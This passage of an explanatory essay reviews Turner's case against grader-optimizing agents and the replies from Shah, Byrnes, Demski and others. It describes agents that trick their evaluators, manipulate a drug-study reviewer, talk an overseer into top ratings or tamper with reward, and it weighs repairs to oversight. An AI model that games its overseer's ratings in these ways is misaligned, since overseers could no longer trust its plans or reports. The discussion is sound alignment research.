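Turner illustrates the difference between wanting a good evaluation and wanting the thing evaluated with a story about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She wants him to take his education seriously and have a good life. Suppose she could make him care either about doing things she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or about actually working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

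Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to score each plan, once for hard work and once for good behaviour, and picks the plan with the highest total. Value-child drops a plan if he expects it would lead him to slack off.

At first both boys study, and both mothers relax. Then evaluation-child gets a bit smarter. His mother has a crush on his gym teacher, and she unknowingly rates plans a little higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. So evaluation-child works a little less and hangs around the gym a little more.

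As he gets much smarter, he studies how his model of her produces its scores. He might discover that if he writes a strange series of symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Eventually he might find an argument so persuasive that it gets the highest possible score, or a plan to build another AI system that will find one for him. Turner thinks such a plan could kill everyone.

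The boy doesn't have to fool his actual mother, because he scores his options using the model of her in his head. He would still choose the blackboard if she watched him closely all day.

In Turner's example, value-child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite on his first day at school. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in maths and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. Value-child compares plans and prefers some to others, but he wants to learn the maths. A plan he would rate highly is a by-product of working out how to do that, whereas evaluation-child wants the highly rated plan itself.

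The story doesn't explain how the mother could produce value-child, and Turner calls both of her options unrealistic. He argues that minds like this are possible, since some people care about working hard. When a commenter asked how to produce one, he said he didn't know how to do it perfectly. His guesses included giving the child sweets and praise for working hard, stressing why he was getting them, and showing him stories with hard-working heroes. Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes both question whether such a mind would be as safe as Turner suggests.

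### Why he thinks it's more than an imperfect proxy

One could describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Here the measure is the mother's evaluation, an imperfect stand-in for hard work. Turner says this description may be accurate but leaves out something important.

He asks readers to imagine two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. He thinks both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that a superintelligent AI system aligned to evaluations of diamonds wouldn't.

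In each pair, at least one goal differs from simply wanting diamonds. Turner compares the goals by what happens step by step, rather than by how close each one is to wanting diamonds. As they get smarter, the person who likes white diamonds gets better at finding, making and keeping diamonds, while the AI system gets better at finding whatever raises the score. The system makes diamonds only as long as that is the best way to raise it.

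Turner compares the second design to building a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. This might be possible, but he thinks it would be deeply unwise to try.

This is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of mismatch. Wanting pink diamonds, unlike wanting high evaluations, is still wanting diamonds. But the example is persuasive partly because the difference in colour is so mild, whereas Shah's reply concerns an agent that ends up valuing something that only resembles diamonds.

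### What he isn't objecting to

Turner has no objection to using ratings as a training signal. He thinks of reward as a chisel that shapes the agent, and points out that a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, though this is only a step towards the behaviour they want.

He also agrees that designers could use a grader to make the actor care about diamonds directly. His criticism applies only to designs in which the finished agent is supposed to care about the grader's output.

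His argument also doesn't require the agent to tamper with the grader. Earlier work on AI safety discussed an agent that receives its reward from a box. If the agent predicts and maximizes future reward, it may rewire the box to give more reward. One fix is to have the agent evaluate possible futures with the current box. It then sees no advantage in rewiring the box, since the current box doesn't score a future highly just because a rewired box would.

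Turner points out that evaluation-child already works this way. The child uses his present model of his mother to judge possible plans and has no wish to change the model. He still ends up at the blackboard, because the unaltered model gives that plan a ridiculously high score. So stopping the agent from tampering with the drug reviewer's rating form wouldn't be enough, because her 0.95 for the flawed study is her honest judgement.

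Comparing plans and picking the best is also fine. If Turner thinks of five things he could do with his brother today and chooses the one that sounds most fun, he isn't a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. He might then accept a plan that tricked him into expecting fun. In December 2022, he added a note clarifying that a grader-optimizer is an agent that mainly or only optimizes the grader's output.

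Someone also objected that the argument proves too much. A grader could give 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one extremely specific way, and 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximizes this score will sit down and chew gum, as intended, because a grader that just lists the plans people want has no errors for the agent to exploit. Turner agreed, and mentioned that Hubinger had made a similar point to him a few months earlier.

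He then put his claim more carefully, saying that nobody knows how to design an agent that searches over plans in the real world for the highest-scoring one and returns a plan that people want but could not have specified themselves. This version is still a problem for approval-based amplification, whose main attraction is that people may recognise good plans they couldn't have written.

### Small choices, safe graders and Turner's confidence

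The number of options the agent searches matters too. Turner concedes that approval-directed agents like Christiano's Arthur choose between actions rather than whole plans. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans, but the agent compares only 10 actions at a time. When the set of actions is small, Turner expects the problem of misleading inputs to be "pretty tame", although the approach may have other problems.

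If the drug-study agent can only answer "approve", "reject" or "collect more data", the reviewer can consider in advance how she would react to each answer. But Turner expects smart agents to find seriously misleading actions once an action can be, for example, a three-paragraph description in English. A 300-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^1200 possible versions. Nearly all are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many for anyone to check. A study plan is much longer than 300 words, so the reviewer won't be able to consider every answer in advance for most of the work people would want help with.

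Games are another easier case. Turner thinks it is fine to reward a chess program for winning, because a program can see the whole board and check whether a game is won. But his essay with Baker lists tic-tac-toe among the tasks whose grader a superintelligent agent would exploit. The cases differ because the agent in the essay considers plans in the wider world, where it could do many things besides place a mark on a grid.

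Turner accepts that safe graders exist in the mathematical sense. Some function gives its highest score to a plan that people would really want, and an agent could maximize that function without harm. But he doesn't think anyone will find such a function or that people should try.

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident of the same when the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. He is also 95% confident that graders will give high scores to some inputs that have nothing to do with what people wanted to grade. His reasons are that the number of possible inputs is exponentially large, the agents searching through them would be superintelligent, and real-world tasks have no crisp definition of success.

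These figures are Turner's estimates, not experimental results. They also concern whether a grader has any exploitable weakness, not how often an agent would find one in ordinary use. A drug-study model with limited time and ability might never find the plan that would fool its reviewer. Researchers disagree about how secure an amplified overseer could become.

### Building parts that work against each other

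Turner would rather not need a secure grader, even if someone could build one. He appeals to the non-adversarial principle, which holds that people should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them. Running such a computation is a mistake even if it never finds a way to do harm, and at the very least it wastes computing power. The analogy that accompanies the principle is that nobody builds a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again.

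In an actor-grader design, the actor looks for ways to get a high score, including ways to trick the grader, and the grader has to work to avoid being tricked. The actor doesn't want to make diamonds, but the designers hope that the grader succeeds and that the two together produce them.

Turner imagines searching every possible plan for the one he would evaluate most highly. He would have to think about the most manipulative ideas anyone could present to him, and make sure he rated none of them unusually well. He would do better not to think about most of them. He believes an agent that wants diamonds would reach the same conclusion, because fooling itself about diamonds wouldn't get it any.

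One commenter pointed out that charitable funders already deal with people who design proposals to impress them, and that funders respond by making their evaluations harder to game rather than giving up on grant-making. Turner replied that this makes sense in a world that already contains people who want status and power, but that someone designing a charitable system from scratch should not fill it with agents that care only about the funders' evaluations.

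That reply works if designers can choose what their agents want. If they can't be sure of getting an agent that cares about patients, they may still need a reviewer who is hard to fool, as funders do. The principle is therefore a stronger reason not to aim for an agent that wants ratings than to stop improving the people and systems that give them.

### What happens if approval-based amplification succeeds

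If a run of approval-based amplification fully succeeded by Hubinger's definition of inner alignment, it would produce a model that tries to get Amp(M)'s approval. That model is the agent in reading (b), which wants high ratings for their own sake.

Turner quotes two other statements of the same goal. Hubinger later defined inner alignment as getting a model that optimizes the loss or reward function it was trained on. Christiano, in an interview with Daniel Filan, described a strategy of first developing an objective that captures what humans want, then building a system that has internalized that objective and optimizes for nothing else. If the objective is the reviewer's rating, an agent built exactly this way will have no separate concern for the patients.

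Relaxed adversarial training doesn't change this result. In the earlier example of a combined rating, the overseer's 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe cut the persuasive false answer's rating from 0.95 to 0.45, below the sound answer's 0.75. An agent that wants a high combined rating has a reason to find a version of the false answer that looks safer. If it can bring her estimate down to 1% without losing any of the original score, the false answer gets 0.90 and beats the sound answer.

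Checking for myopia doesn't rule out this agent either, because an agent that cares only about the rating of its current answer passes the check.

The overseer could go further and inspect M for any wish to fool her, which might give her a safer model if it worked. But a model that turned down a higher rating because the answer was misleading would not be trying as hard as it could to maximize her approval, so by Hubinger's definition it would be a partial failure of inner alignment.

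Hubinger warns that he chose particular versions of the proposals to analyse, and that their supporters might not endorse those versions. Some supporters of approval-based amplification may therefore not want M to be motivated by approval at all.

### Two hard problems in place of one

Turner argues that splitting alignment into an outer and an inner problem makes it harder. The designers first need a grader that holds up against everything a smart agent might propose, and then they have to make the agent care only about that grader's verdict. He thinks each step may be harder than the original alignment problem.

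One of Turner's reasons for doubting the first step is that simple goals don't seem to help. He says researchers have failed to specify a safe goal even for making diamonds, or for duplicating a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. If the difficulty came from the task, the strawberry goal should be much easier to specify than human values, which are complicated. Turner concludes that the difficulty comes from needing a grader that can withstand an agent looking for its errors. He admits that the same failures could simply be evidence that alignment is hard.

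Turner's second step draws on human behavior. The human brain has reward circuitry that responds to things like sugar, but people don't generally devote their lives to activating it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing his future reward. Turner infers that past rewards shaped the soldier's values without making reward his goal. If so, human values came about through what researchers would call a failure of inner alignment, and insisting on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced them.

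He gives this comparison little weight. He guesses that it provides about one bit of evidence against the outer-inner approach, enough to double the odds against it. AI systems learn differently from people, and whether training on ratings tends to produce an agent that wants them is a separate question.

### Why a stronger overseer doesn't reassure him

Amplification is supposed to make the reviewer harder to fool. Turner and Baker consider an extreme version, in which amplified humans spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan will produce and then write down their estimate. They still expect some plan to fool these reviewers, because there are so many possible plans and human minds aren't secure. In their view, some long sequence of actions would impair everyone's thinking so that they stop early and write down a huge number.

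Such a plan might be extremely hard to find, so the example applies more to an unlimited search than to a real agent. Turner's more practical argument is about overseers and agents that improve together. The drug reviewer gets better helpers each round, so perhaps she can always stay ahead of the model she rates. People who find this plausible usually point out that judging a plan is easier than coming up with one.

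Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the plan's author knows how the grader works and is trying to fool her. If the grader scores plans by how many diamonds they will make, and the author wants only a high score, an honest plan may not be the author's best choice. Turner doubts that a human-level grader could resist being fooled by a human-level author, and he doesn't see why the grader would do better as both become more capable.

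Turner also thinks the scheme requires too much of the overseer. To stay ahead of the agent, she would have to correctly grade every plan it is smart enough to consider. She can recover from some mistakes during training. If she misses the biased patient groups in this round, a better helper may notice them in the next, and training will then push against the false answer. But she can't recover if someone carries out a plan that does permanent damage before anyone notices its flaw.

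In his essay on the two hard problems, Turner considers the objection that one overseer may be harder to fool than another. He replies that under strong enough optimization the difference won't matter, because the agent will find the weaknesses of both. But this reply is about the limit of optimization, and an overseer with fewer blind spots may be good enough for an agent of a given ability.

Turner thinks even an honest grader isn't enough. In one line of research, a very capable model is supposed to report truthfully whether a diamond is still in its room. He had earlier concluded that a brute-force search for plans that get a "yes" from this truthful reporter would still fail to keep the diamond there.

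The essay with Baker also considers several ways to repair the actor-grader design.

| Repair | Reply |
|---|---|
| Rule out plans that look suspicious | This amounts to scoring every possible plan well enough, which is the original problem. |
| Penalize the agent for thinking about the grader's weaknesses | Someone would have to be able to read the agent's thoughts, and a plan might fool that check too. |
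| Pick any plan above a high score instead of the very best | A random plan above the line might still involve building a dangerous AI system. |
| Pick at random from the top-rated share of some starting set of plans | Nobody has said which starting set and which share would give mostly plans that make real diamonds. |

These replies are brief, and some are questions rather than refutations. Picking at random from the better half of a set of human-written study plans, for instance, would greatly limit the search. Turner himself attributes people's relative safety partly to how few plans they consider. But an agent limited to ordinary plans would also lose much of what makes ratings attractive. Turner recommends giving the agent a different goal instead of adding graders or making them smarter.

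### Which of the three readings survive

This objection does not apply to reading (a), in which ratings shape the agent and it may end up wanting anything. Turner recommends thinking about training this way. The reviewer can keep rating drug studies with help from copies of the model, as long as nobody is trying to produce an agent that wants the ratings.

His objection is to reading (b). The objection applies to approval-based amplification when the designers want M to be motivated by the amplified overseer's ratings. It also applies to Christiano's Arthur, if Arthur's final goal is the rating he expects from Hugh and his actions can be as rich as a page of text. It holds even though Hugh is imaginary and has plenty of time to think.

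Reading (c) avoids this objection, but only if it differs from (b). An agent that treats the reviewer's ratings only as evidence of what she wants has no reason to seek her mistaken rating of 0.95, which makes it more like value-child.

But the designers might define "what the overseer wants" as whatever an ideal version of her would rate most highly. An agent whose final goal is to find plans with that rating again fits reading (b), with a wiser grader. Turner applies his objection to proposals like this, including one in which the agent asks what a simulated universe of superintelligent judges would think of a plan.

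Turner allows one exception, in which relying on an idealized judge isn't grader-optimization. An AI system might correctly work out which program a wise and altruistic branch of humanity would recommend, run that program and shut itself off. The system would use their judgement without searching for something that will impress them. He mentions this case only to show that such an exception exists, and thinks it has almost no chance of working in time.

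Turner's argument applies most directly to an agent whose main or only concern is its rating. It is harder to apply to agents with mixed motives, and Turner expects AI systems to end up valuing many things, as people do. A drug-study model might care about the patients and accurate statistics as well as the reviewer's rating. Such a model may submit the sound plan at 0.80 while still being somewhat tempted by the 0.95.

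## Would an agent with values of its own avoid the problem?

Turner recommends training an agent to care about diamonds, or patients, instead of someone's evaluation of them. In the comments on his essays, Rohin Shah argued that such an agent could fail for much the same reason as one that cares about evaluations. They disagree about whether the danger comes from wanting evaluations or from any strong search for plans that meet an imperfect target.

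Shah argues that a useful AI system selects its plans strongly, so every alignment proposal needs a reason why the system would select them for good outcomes instead of something else. In nearly all the proposals he finds promising, the reason is that humans provide information about what is good, which influences the plans the system selects. This is also true of Turner's value-child, whose mother uses what she knows about a good life to give him his values. If she gets this slightly wrong, he will select his plans strongly for something slightly different.

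Shah asks why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He has no interest in tricking his mother, but she still doesn't get what she wanted.

The drug-study model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the reviewer tended to rate studies with clear results highly, and the model came to value clear results for their own sake. It might then leave out the patients who make a result less clear, even if it never thinks about the reviewer's blind spots.

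Shah accepts that an agent with exactly the right values would avoid the problem, but he considers such an agent about as unrealistic as a perfect overseer. He expects one of the two to work better in practice, but it isn't obvious to him which.

### How exact does a value have to be?

Turner replied that an agent doesn't need perfect values, and explained why in a follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022). He uses "value" to mean something that influences a person's decisions in certain situations. Someone who values candy might reach for it when she sees it, plan to get some when she is hungry, and salivate when she hears the word. If she stopped salivating, she would still value candy. Similarly, one student may care a bit more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably learn a lot and get good grades.

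Other values can also make up for a bad one. Turner imagines a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself before he goes, his other values will lead him to stay away and try to change.

Shah was worried about trainers rewarding the wrong thing, not about missing pieces like these. For example, they might reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds that they mistook for real ones. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which leads to diamonds at first and later to a universe full of clear quartz.

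Turner's examples show that a patchy value can still be aimed at the right thing. Shah's agents value the wrong things, and a capable agent will pursue those just as effectively. When a reader objected that a small change in an agent's values might suddenly make it favour a terrible plan, Turner agreed that such shifts are a key danger. He wants to find out which changes cause them.

A lot depends on how trainers would instil the right value. Turner describes one possibility in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). The trainers reward an agent for approaching a diamond, then replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the agent for approaching those. This should discourage it from valuing gems or shiny objects in general. They do this training early, before the agent knows enough about its training to behave well just to protect some other value.

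This requires trainers who can tell a diamond from an imitation. For the drug-study model, they would need studies that look sound but aren't, and they would have to recognise the flaws themselves.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, describes a further difficulty in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). Suppose a system learns from human-labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. It might learn the intended concept, or "whatever the humans labelled as building a bridge". The second concept will always fit the labels at least as well, because it matches even the mistaken ones. More examples can't rule it out, because they are labelled too. Demski suggests asking people to classify examples from imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling bridges. But people would then have to understand the system's model of the world well enough to judge those examples.

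### Avoiding one's own mistakes

Turner's main reply is that an agent that wants diamonds gains nothing by fooling itself about them. For example, it won't think in detail about a superintelligence that would persuade it to do something else, because it predicts that doing so would leave it with fewer diamonds. A grader-optimizer might choose to be persuaded if that led to a higher evaluation.

The optimizer's curse still applies to the agent that values diamonds. But the agent can reflect on how it searches, and Turner expects it to avoid searches that seem likely to fool it.

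Vivek Hebbar, one of Turner's readers, suggested a way to make sense of this. Suppose an agent cares about some ideal measure of value, U, but can only estimate it with an imperfect evaluator, E. The agent could use E to judge the plan "search as widely as possible for whatever E scores highest". If E accounts for its own weaknesses, it gives this plan a low score, because the search would probably find a plan that E overrates. Turner liked the comment, but he thinks people don't have an ideal measure like U, only many influences on their decisions, some of which affect what they think about next.

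Shah gave an example in which this is less reassuring. An agent that values diamonds finds that it can save energy by allowing some impurities, but it isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It has so many factories that even a tiny saving matters, so it spends time examining its concept of a diamond. One could describe its search for savings as a search for errors in that concept. Turner replied that his agent wants to avoid such errors, whereas a grader-optimizer looks for them.

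But Shah asked what makes something an error. If an agent's real goal is to believe that it has made many diamonds, it isn't making an error when it arranges to believe this. It might even protect that goal carefully, for example by researching whether it would still be the one having the belief after it put electrodes in its brain. Only the people who wanted diamonds would call its choice an error, and they would say the same of the agent that fills the universe with quartz.

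Agents with values can also fool themselves. Turner gives the example of someone who wants a golden laptop and tells himself that buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. Because he wants the luxury, he has come up with an argument that appeals to his altruism. Turner expects an agent to stop doing this once it is smart enough to settle conflicts between its values.

### The programmer offstage

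Steven Byrnes argued that Turner's proposal hides the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds. Her idea of a diamond may differ from the grader's if she builds an agent that maximizes a grader's score, or from the agent's if she builds one that values diamonds. In either case, she may think the agent has found a loophole, while the agent that values diamonds may think it has found a brilliant new way to make them.

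Turner answers this kind of argument in his follow-up essay. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for ways their tastes differ. Turner accepts that an agent that values paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people. But he attributes this to the agent's reasons for taking power from them, which he considers a different problem from exploiting a grader's errors.

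A grader-optimizer and an agent with values of its own can fail in different ways, and designers may need different tools for each. For example, a better grader might help with a grader-optimizer but do nothing to stop a finished agent that values paperclips. But someone choosing between the two designs has to consider both kinds of failure, and Turner's argument is mainly about one of them.

Byrnes also thought that Turner was objecting to simple, unchanging graders applied to an enormous range of plans. A grader could also check whether a plan seems sketchy, or compare it with a billion known patterns and average the results. Losing a few of those patterns would probably make little difference, just as a person can lose part of her liking for candy and still like it. After they talked, Turner blamed his own unclear writing for the apparent disagreement. This led him to write a December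 2022 note on what counts as a grader-optimizer, but the note doesn't solve the programmer's problem.

### A program that improves its own plans

Turner's follow-up essay includes some preliminary pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for an agent that values diamonds. It works as follows.

1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model, W, predicts the consequences, and its "diamond shard", D, scores them.
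2. A generator proposes five changes to the plan.
3. The agent predicts and scores the consequences of each change, and accepts the first one that raises the score.
4. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, then carries out the plan.

In symbols, the agent replaces plan p with p′ if

D(W(p′)) > D(W(p))

The printed code predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, which appears to be a slip.

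This surprised Shah because the program looked like an ordinary planner. The generator and the loop seem to exist only to raise the diamond score. If that makes the program a grader-optimizer, then Turner has described a grader-optimizer that could plausibly work. If it doesn't, Shah wanted to know what change would make it one.

Turner first answered that one would replace D with a function that scores a plan by how highly the agent's diamond evaluator will rate it. Suppose the agent is considering the following two plans.

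| Plan | Predicted diamonds | Predicted output of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the method of making diamonds | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Trick the evaluator | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The original program improves its method, while the changed program tricks the evaluator.

Shah replied that the right-hand column depends on how good the evaluator is. If the evaluator can examine the whole plan and detect the trick, it might give the plan a score of 0, and the changed program would then make diamonds too. The original program also has to detect tricks, because its world model must correctly predict that no diamonds will result. Since both programs use the same generator and loop, Shah thought Turner needed to show that the evaluator would be much worse at detecting tricks than the world model.

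Turner then added that the generators would differ as well. A vegan activist and a businessman judge plans differently and also come up with different ones, because they have spent years caring about different things. If training had rewarded an agent for high outputs from its evaluator, its generator might readily produce plans to study how the evaluator works, whereas an agent that had learned to pursue diamonds would probably produce plans involving diamonds.

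Shah accepted this but pointed out that the argument now depended on how each agent was trained. Turner had been comparing finished agents without saying which rewards produced them. A trainer who mistakes pictures for diamonds could give the original program a generator full of ideas about pictures.

### Looking for a definition

Shah wanted a definition of a grader-optimizer that included agents that approval-direction or amplification might plausibly produce but excluded Turner's diamond program. The definition also had to show why grader-optimizers were likely to be disastrous without giving an equally good reason to fear agents with values. He tried two definitions himself.

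- The grader is complicit. Both the planner and the grader want the grader's output to be high, so the grader itself favours plans that trick it. This excludes the diamond program, but it doesn't clearly include an approval-directed agent, whose overseer would object to being tricked.
- The planner models the grader. It thinks about how the grader works and how to fool it. But Turner expects agents with values to think about their own judgement too, in order to protect it.

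Turner rejected the idea that the grader is complicit, because the part of the agent that wants high evaluations is tricking a different part. He described a grader-optimizer as an agent that makes decisions mainly to get the highest output from some evaluator, and plans around what that output will be. He said an agent with values instead uses its evaluator to make a plan more or less attractive. He admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, which was why he had relied on examples.

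He also compared the diamond program to gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent is meant to reduce a neural network's error, but the whole process doesn't reliably find the lowest possible error. For example, a small network can reach a lower error by learning from a larger one than by training directly. Turner inferred that a series of local improvements is very different from a search for the best possible score. Shah thought treating them as similar was still a decent approximation.

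Turner suggested that he and Shah now agreed that the diamond program isn't a grader-optimizer and that approval-directed agents are. Shah said he didn't think he agreed, because he still had no clear concept that would separate the two.

| Task | Turner | Shah, in Turner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a grader-optimizer as intended | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from it once trained | Extremely hard | Very hard |
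| Train an agent with the intended values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from it once trained | Hard | Hard |

Shah's reply neither confirmed nor corrected these ratings. Shah and Turner agreed more about what training would produce. Shah thought AI systems in the near to medium term would probably have direct goals, even if developers trained them with amplification, and Turner agreed that amplification would produce such agents. Shah therefore saw amplification as useful either way, since it could help trainers notice that an agent had picked up a slightly wrong value.

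### One requirement or two?

Another commenter defended Turner's approach because it has fewer requirements. Both designs require the agent to have the intended motive, but a grader-optimizer also needs a grader that it can't exploit. Someone might still fool an agent that values diamonds into making worthless crystals, but the agent would be trying to avoid that.

Shah replied that meeting either requirement depends on evaluating an agent's plans accurately. Trainers who can't do this will sometimes reward plans that come from the wrong values, so they won't instil the right ones. If they can, they already have a grader that is hard to exploit. He called this argument very loose. For example, solving 80% of the evaluation problem might be enough to instil good values, while a safe grader-optimizer might require 99% or more.

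This may be the best reason to prefer Turner's approach. If the drug-study model wants the reviewer's ratings, she has to keep rating its plans correctly for as long as it runs, including after it becomes much smarter. She no longer has to rate every new plan correctly if the model has learned to care about patients.

Shah doubts that it would be safe to let an agent with values become smarter without supervision. He thinks several people would carelessly destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. An agent would need to think carefully about its values and avoid changes that might damage them. Shah thinks a good grader could enforce the same caution, for example by rejecting a plan that makes the agent much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

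By the end, Shah and the commenter were close to agreement. Both thought understanding the reasons behind an agent's decisions would help, whichever kind of agent people build. The commenter still preferred an agent with values, because a grader-optimizer would need permanent restraint and wouldn't want that restraint to work. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would pick the grader-optimizer, because people don't yet know exactly what they want an agent to value. If nobody is sure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, a grader can give its highest score to a plan that helps people decide.

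### What happens to values as an agent gets smarter

Another commenter doubted that the values Turner describes would last. He imagined value-child moving to an island during a pandemic to live with his grandmother, who never disciplines him and keeps baking cakes. The child's old habits, such as avoiding friends who talk about video games, no longer help. To keep learning, he has to recognise that he values hard work and make new plans to keep working hard.

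This commenter thought that a smart agent would eventually do the same with all its values and combine them into a single measure to maximize. The result might differ greatly from the values it started with. Someone with ordinary, kind instincts might conclude that those instincts all amount to utilitarianism, then do something extreme that they would once have ruled out.

Another reader replied that few people do this, even among those who think a lot about philosophy. Someone who values time with his family probably won't spend years working out a formula for it first. His existing values would also make him reluctant to replace them. This is some evidence about people, but an agent that can rewrite itself might face different pressures.

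In his follow-up essay, Turner responds to a similar objection, that an agent considers more options as it gets smarter, so it could become more likely to choose an overrated one. He answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smarter" in a way that makes it delude itself. He accepts that the agent would have to solve a version of the alignment problem for its successors, but he expects it to have advantages that human designers lack.

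### Letting the present overseer judge

Another possible reply to Turner is to keep the overseer but change when she judges. This reply relies on an analogy Demski drew in 2018.

Demski's name for agents that judge possible futures with their present reward box, the remedy for tampering that Turner discussed, is observation-utility agents. If U_later is the agent's utility function after an action and U_now is its present one, the difference is

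- reward-predicting agent: choose the action with the highest expected U_later
- observation-utility agent: choose the action with the highest expected U_now

This prevents the tampering that Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with its source. The hard problem arises when the utility function depends on what a human likes, because the agent may then manipulate the human without changing its own function. Demski thought approval-directed agents could avoid this by having the human judge individual actions. In Byrnes's version of the analogy, the human as she is now judges the agent's plans, including any plan to change her mind.

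The drug reviewer might rate three plans as follows.

| Plan | Her rating if the plan goes ahead | Her rating now |
|---|---|---|
| A sound study | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Talk her into rating everything 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| A study with a flaw she overlooks | 0.95 | 0.95 |

An agent that maximizes the overseer's later rating will talk her into giving it a 1. Using her present rating prevents this, but the agent then chooses the flawed study because it relies on her present judgement, including the mistakes she already makes.

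Demski named two other problems. People would have to trust a learned model of how the human judges, and the system would have to compete with others that plan ahead. He expected a new approach like this to make many small fixes unnecessary and then to require new ones.

### Pride as a working example

In his March 2026 post, Byrnes gave a proud man as a working example of such an agent. The man admires Hugh for valuing honesty and would love his approval. Even if he is certain he could get it by a trick, the idea repels him when he imagines how Hugh, as he is now, would see the trick.

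Byrnes attributes this to a hypothetical innate drive he calls Approval Reward. When the man thinks of himself as honest, his brain immediately gives him a pleasant feeling, before Hugh hears about it. The imagined Hugh therefore influences which plans the man finds attractive. Other motives can outweigh this influence, so Byrnes doesn't claim that a proud person never cheats.

Byrnes has always doubted iterated amplification. He doesn't think any of its algorithms would work well enough to produce the radically superintelligent systems that concern him most. He expects them to be, at most, part of the background, as search engines are. In a separate post, he argued that a system can't learn how to keep learning by imitation. That argument applies most directly to imitative amplification, since training on ratings could in principle teach a model things that nobody demonstrated.

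He admits two obstacles to modelling AI on pride. One is that a real human can't judge every plan. Even a person in daily life considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful AI system might need billions or trillions of judgements. Its plans would also be in a form people can't read. The system would therefore need a learned stand-in for the overseer, and nobody knows how to get a good one or what would happen when it disagreed with the real person.

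The other obstacle is that the overseer may not understand the system's ideas. Byrnes imagines an AI system inventing futuristic nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. An accurate imitation of the present overseer would have no idea what to think of this. An overseer outside the system could at least wait to see what happened. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether these problems have a solution.

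### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai suggested that people may have the same trouble with ideas their judges can't understand. He asked whether this was why brilliant people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao went into mathematics, where others can check their work, instead of philosophy or long-term strategy. If so, humans aren't proof that the problem can be solved.

Byrnes replied that he meant something narrower. A string theorist might admire Jesus or a cartoon character and take pride in acting the way he imagines they would want. They can't judge his physics, but his admiration for them can still influence how honestly he does his research. Byrnes also thought mathematicians probably choose mathematics partly because they enjoy it.

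This reply makes the second obstacle less serious for honesty than for technical judgement. An imagined reviewer can object to hiding a new drug's side effects without understanding the drug, though she must understand enough to recognise when something counts as hiding them.

Wei Dai answered that he couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of a fictional or historical figure. He thought people in these fields mainly wanted approval from living people. He also saw no feedback that would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Some people may do more good than harm only because their intelligence is limited. If designers limited an AI system's intelligence for this reason, someone else could copy the system and remove the limit.

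Byrnes said that if a few people sometimes act on pride when they are sure nobody will find out, then a brain can work that way, and researchers can study how. He wasn't interested in what people mainly do. He compared this approach to that of the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird. His argument is a good reason to investigate pride, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's worry about drift, because designers would need the motive to be reliable in a system much more capable than the people who inspired it.

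### Is the proud man a grader-optimizer?

At first, Byrnes's proud man looks a lot like Turner's evaluation-child. Both rely on a judge as they currently imagine that judge. Turner used the blackboard to illustrate his claim that relying on the current judge doesn't help if the agent still tries to get the highest possible output from that judge.

They differ in what they want from the judge. Byrnes had made a similar distinction in reply to Turner's earlier essays, and Turner found nothing in it to disagree with. Everyone uses an internal evaluation in the sense that people generally do what feels like a good idea, but a hedonist also makes the good feeling his goal. The proud man wants to be honest, and his feeling about a plan helps him choose. If he wanted the feeling itself, he might look for flattering stories that let him cheat and still feel honest.

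The proud man's imagined judge also knows more than the drug reviewer. When the man considers a trick, the imagined Hugh knows it is a trick because the man does. An agent built this way could show its imagined reviewer the flawed study and explain that it chose the study because she would overlook the flaw. She would then rate the study far below 0.95. This resembles Christiano's idea of applying approval to an agent's internal reasoning.

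So Byrnes and Turner are describing different agents, although the same basic design could produce either one. If the agent's final goal is a high rating from its imagined overseer, and it searches widely enough, it is evaluation-child. If it has adopted the overseer's standards and applies them to its own thinking, it is closer to reading (c), the agent that wants what the overseer wants. Byrnes believes people develop this kind of pride through a lifetime of approval. If he is right, rewarding people with approval can produce someone who will act against the wishes of everyone whose approval they want.

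## Can an amplified overseer withstand the agent it rates?

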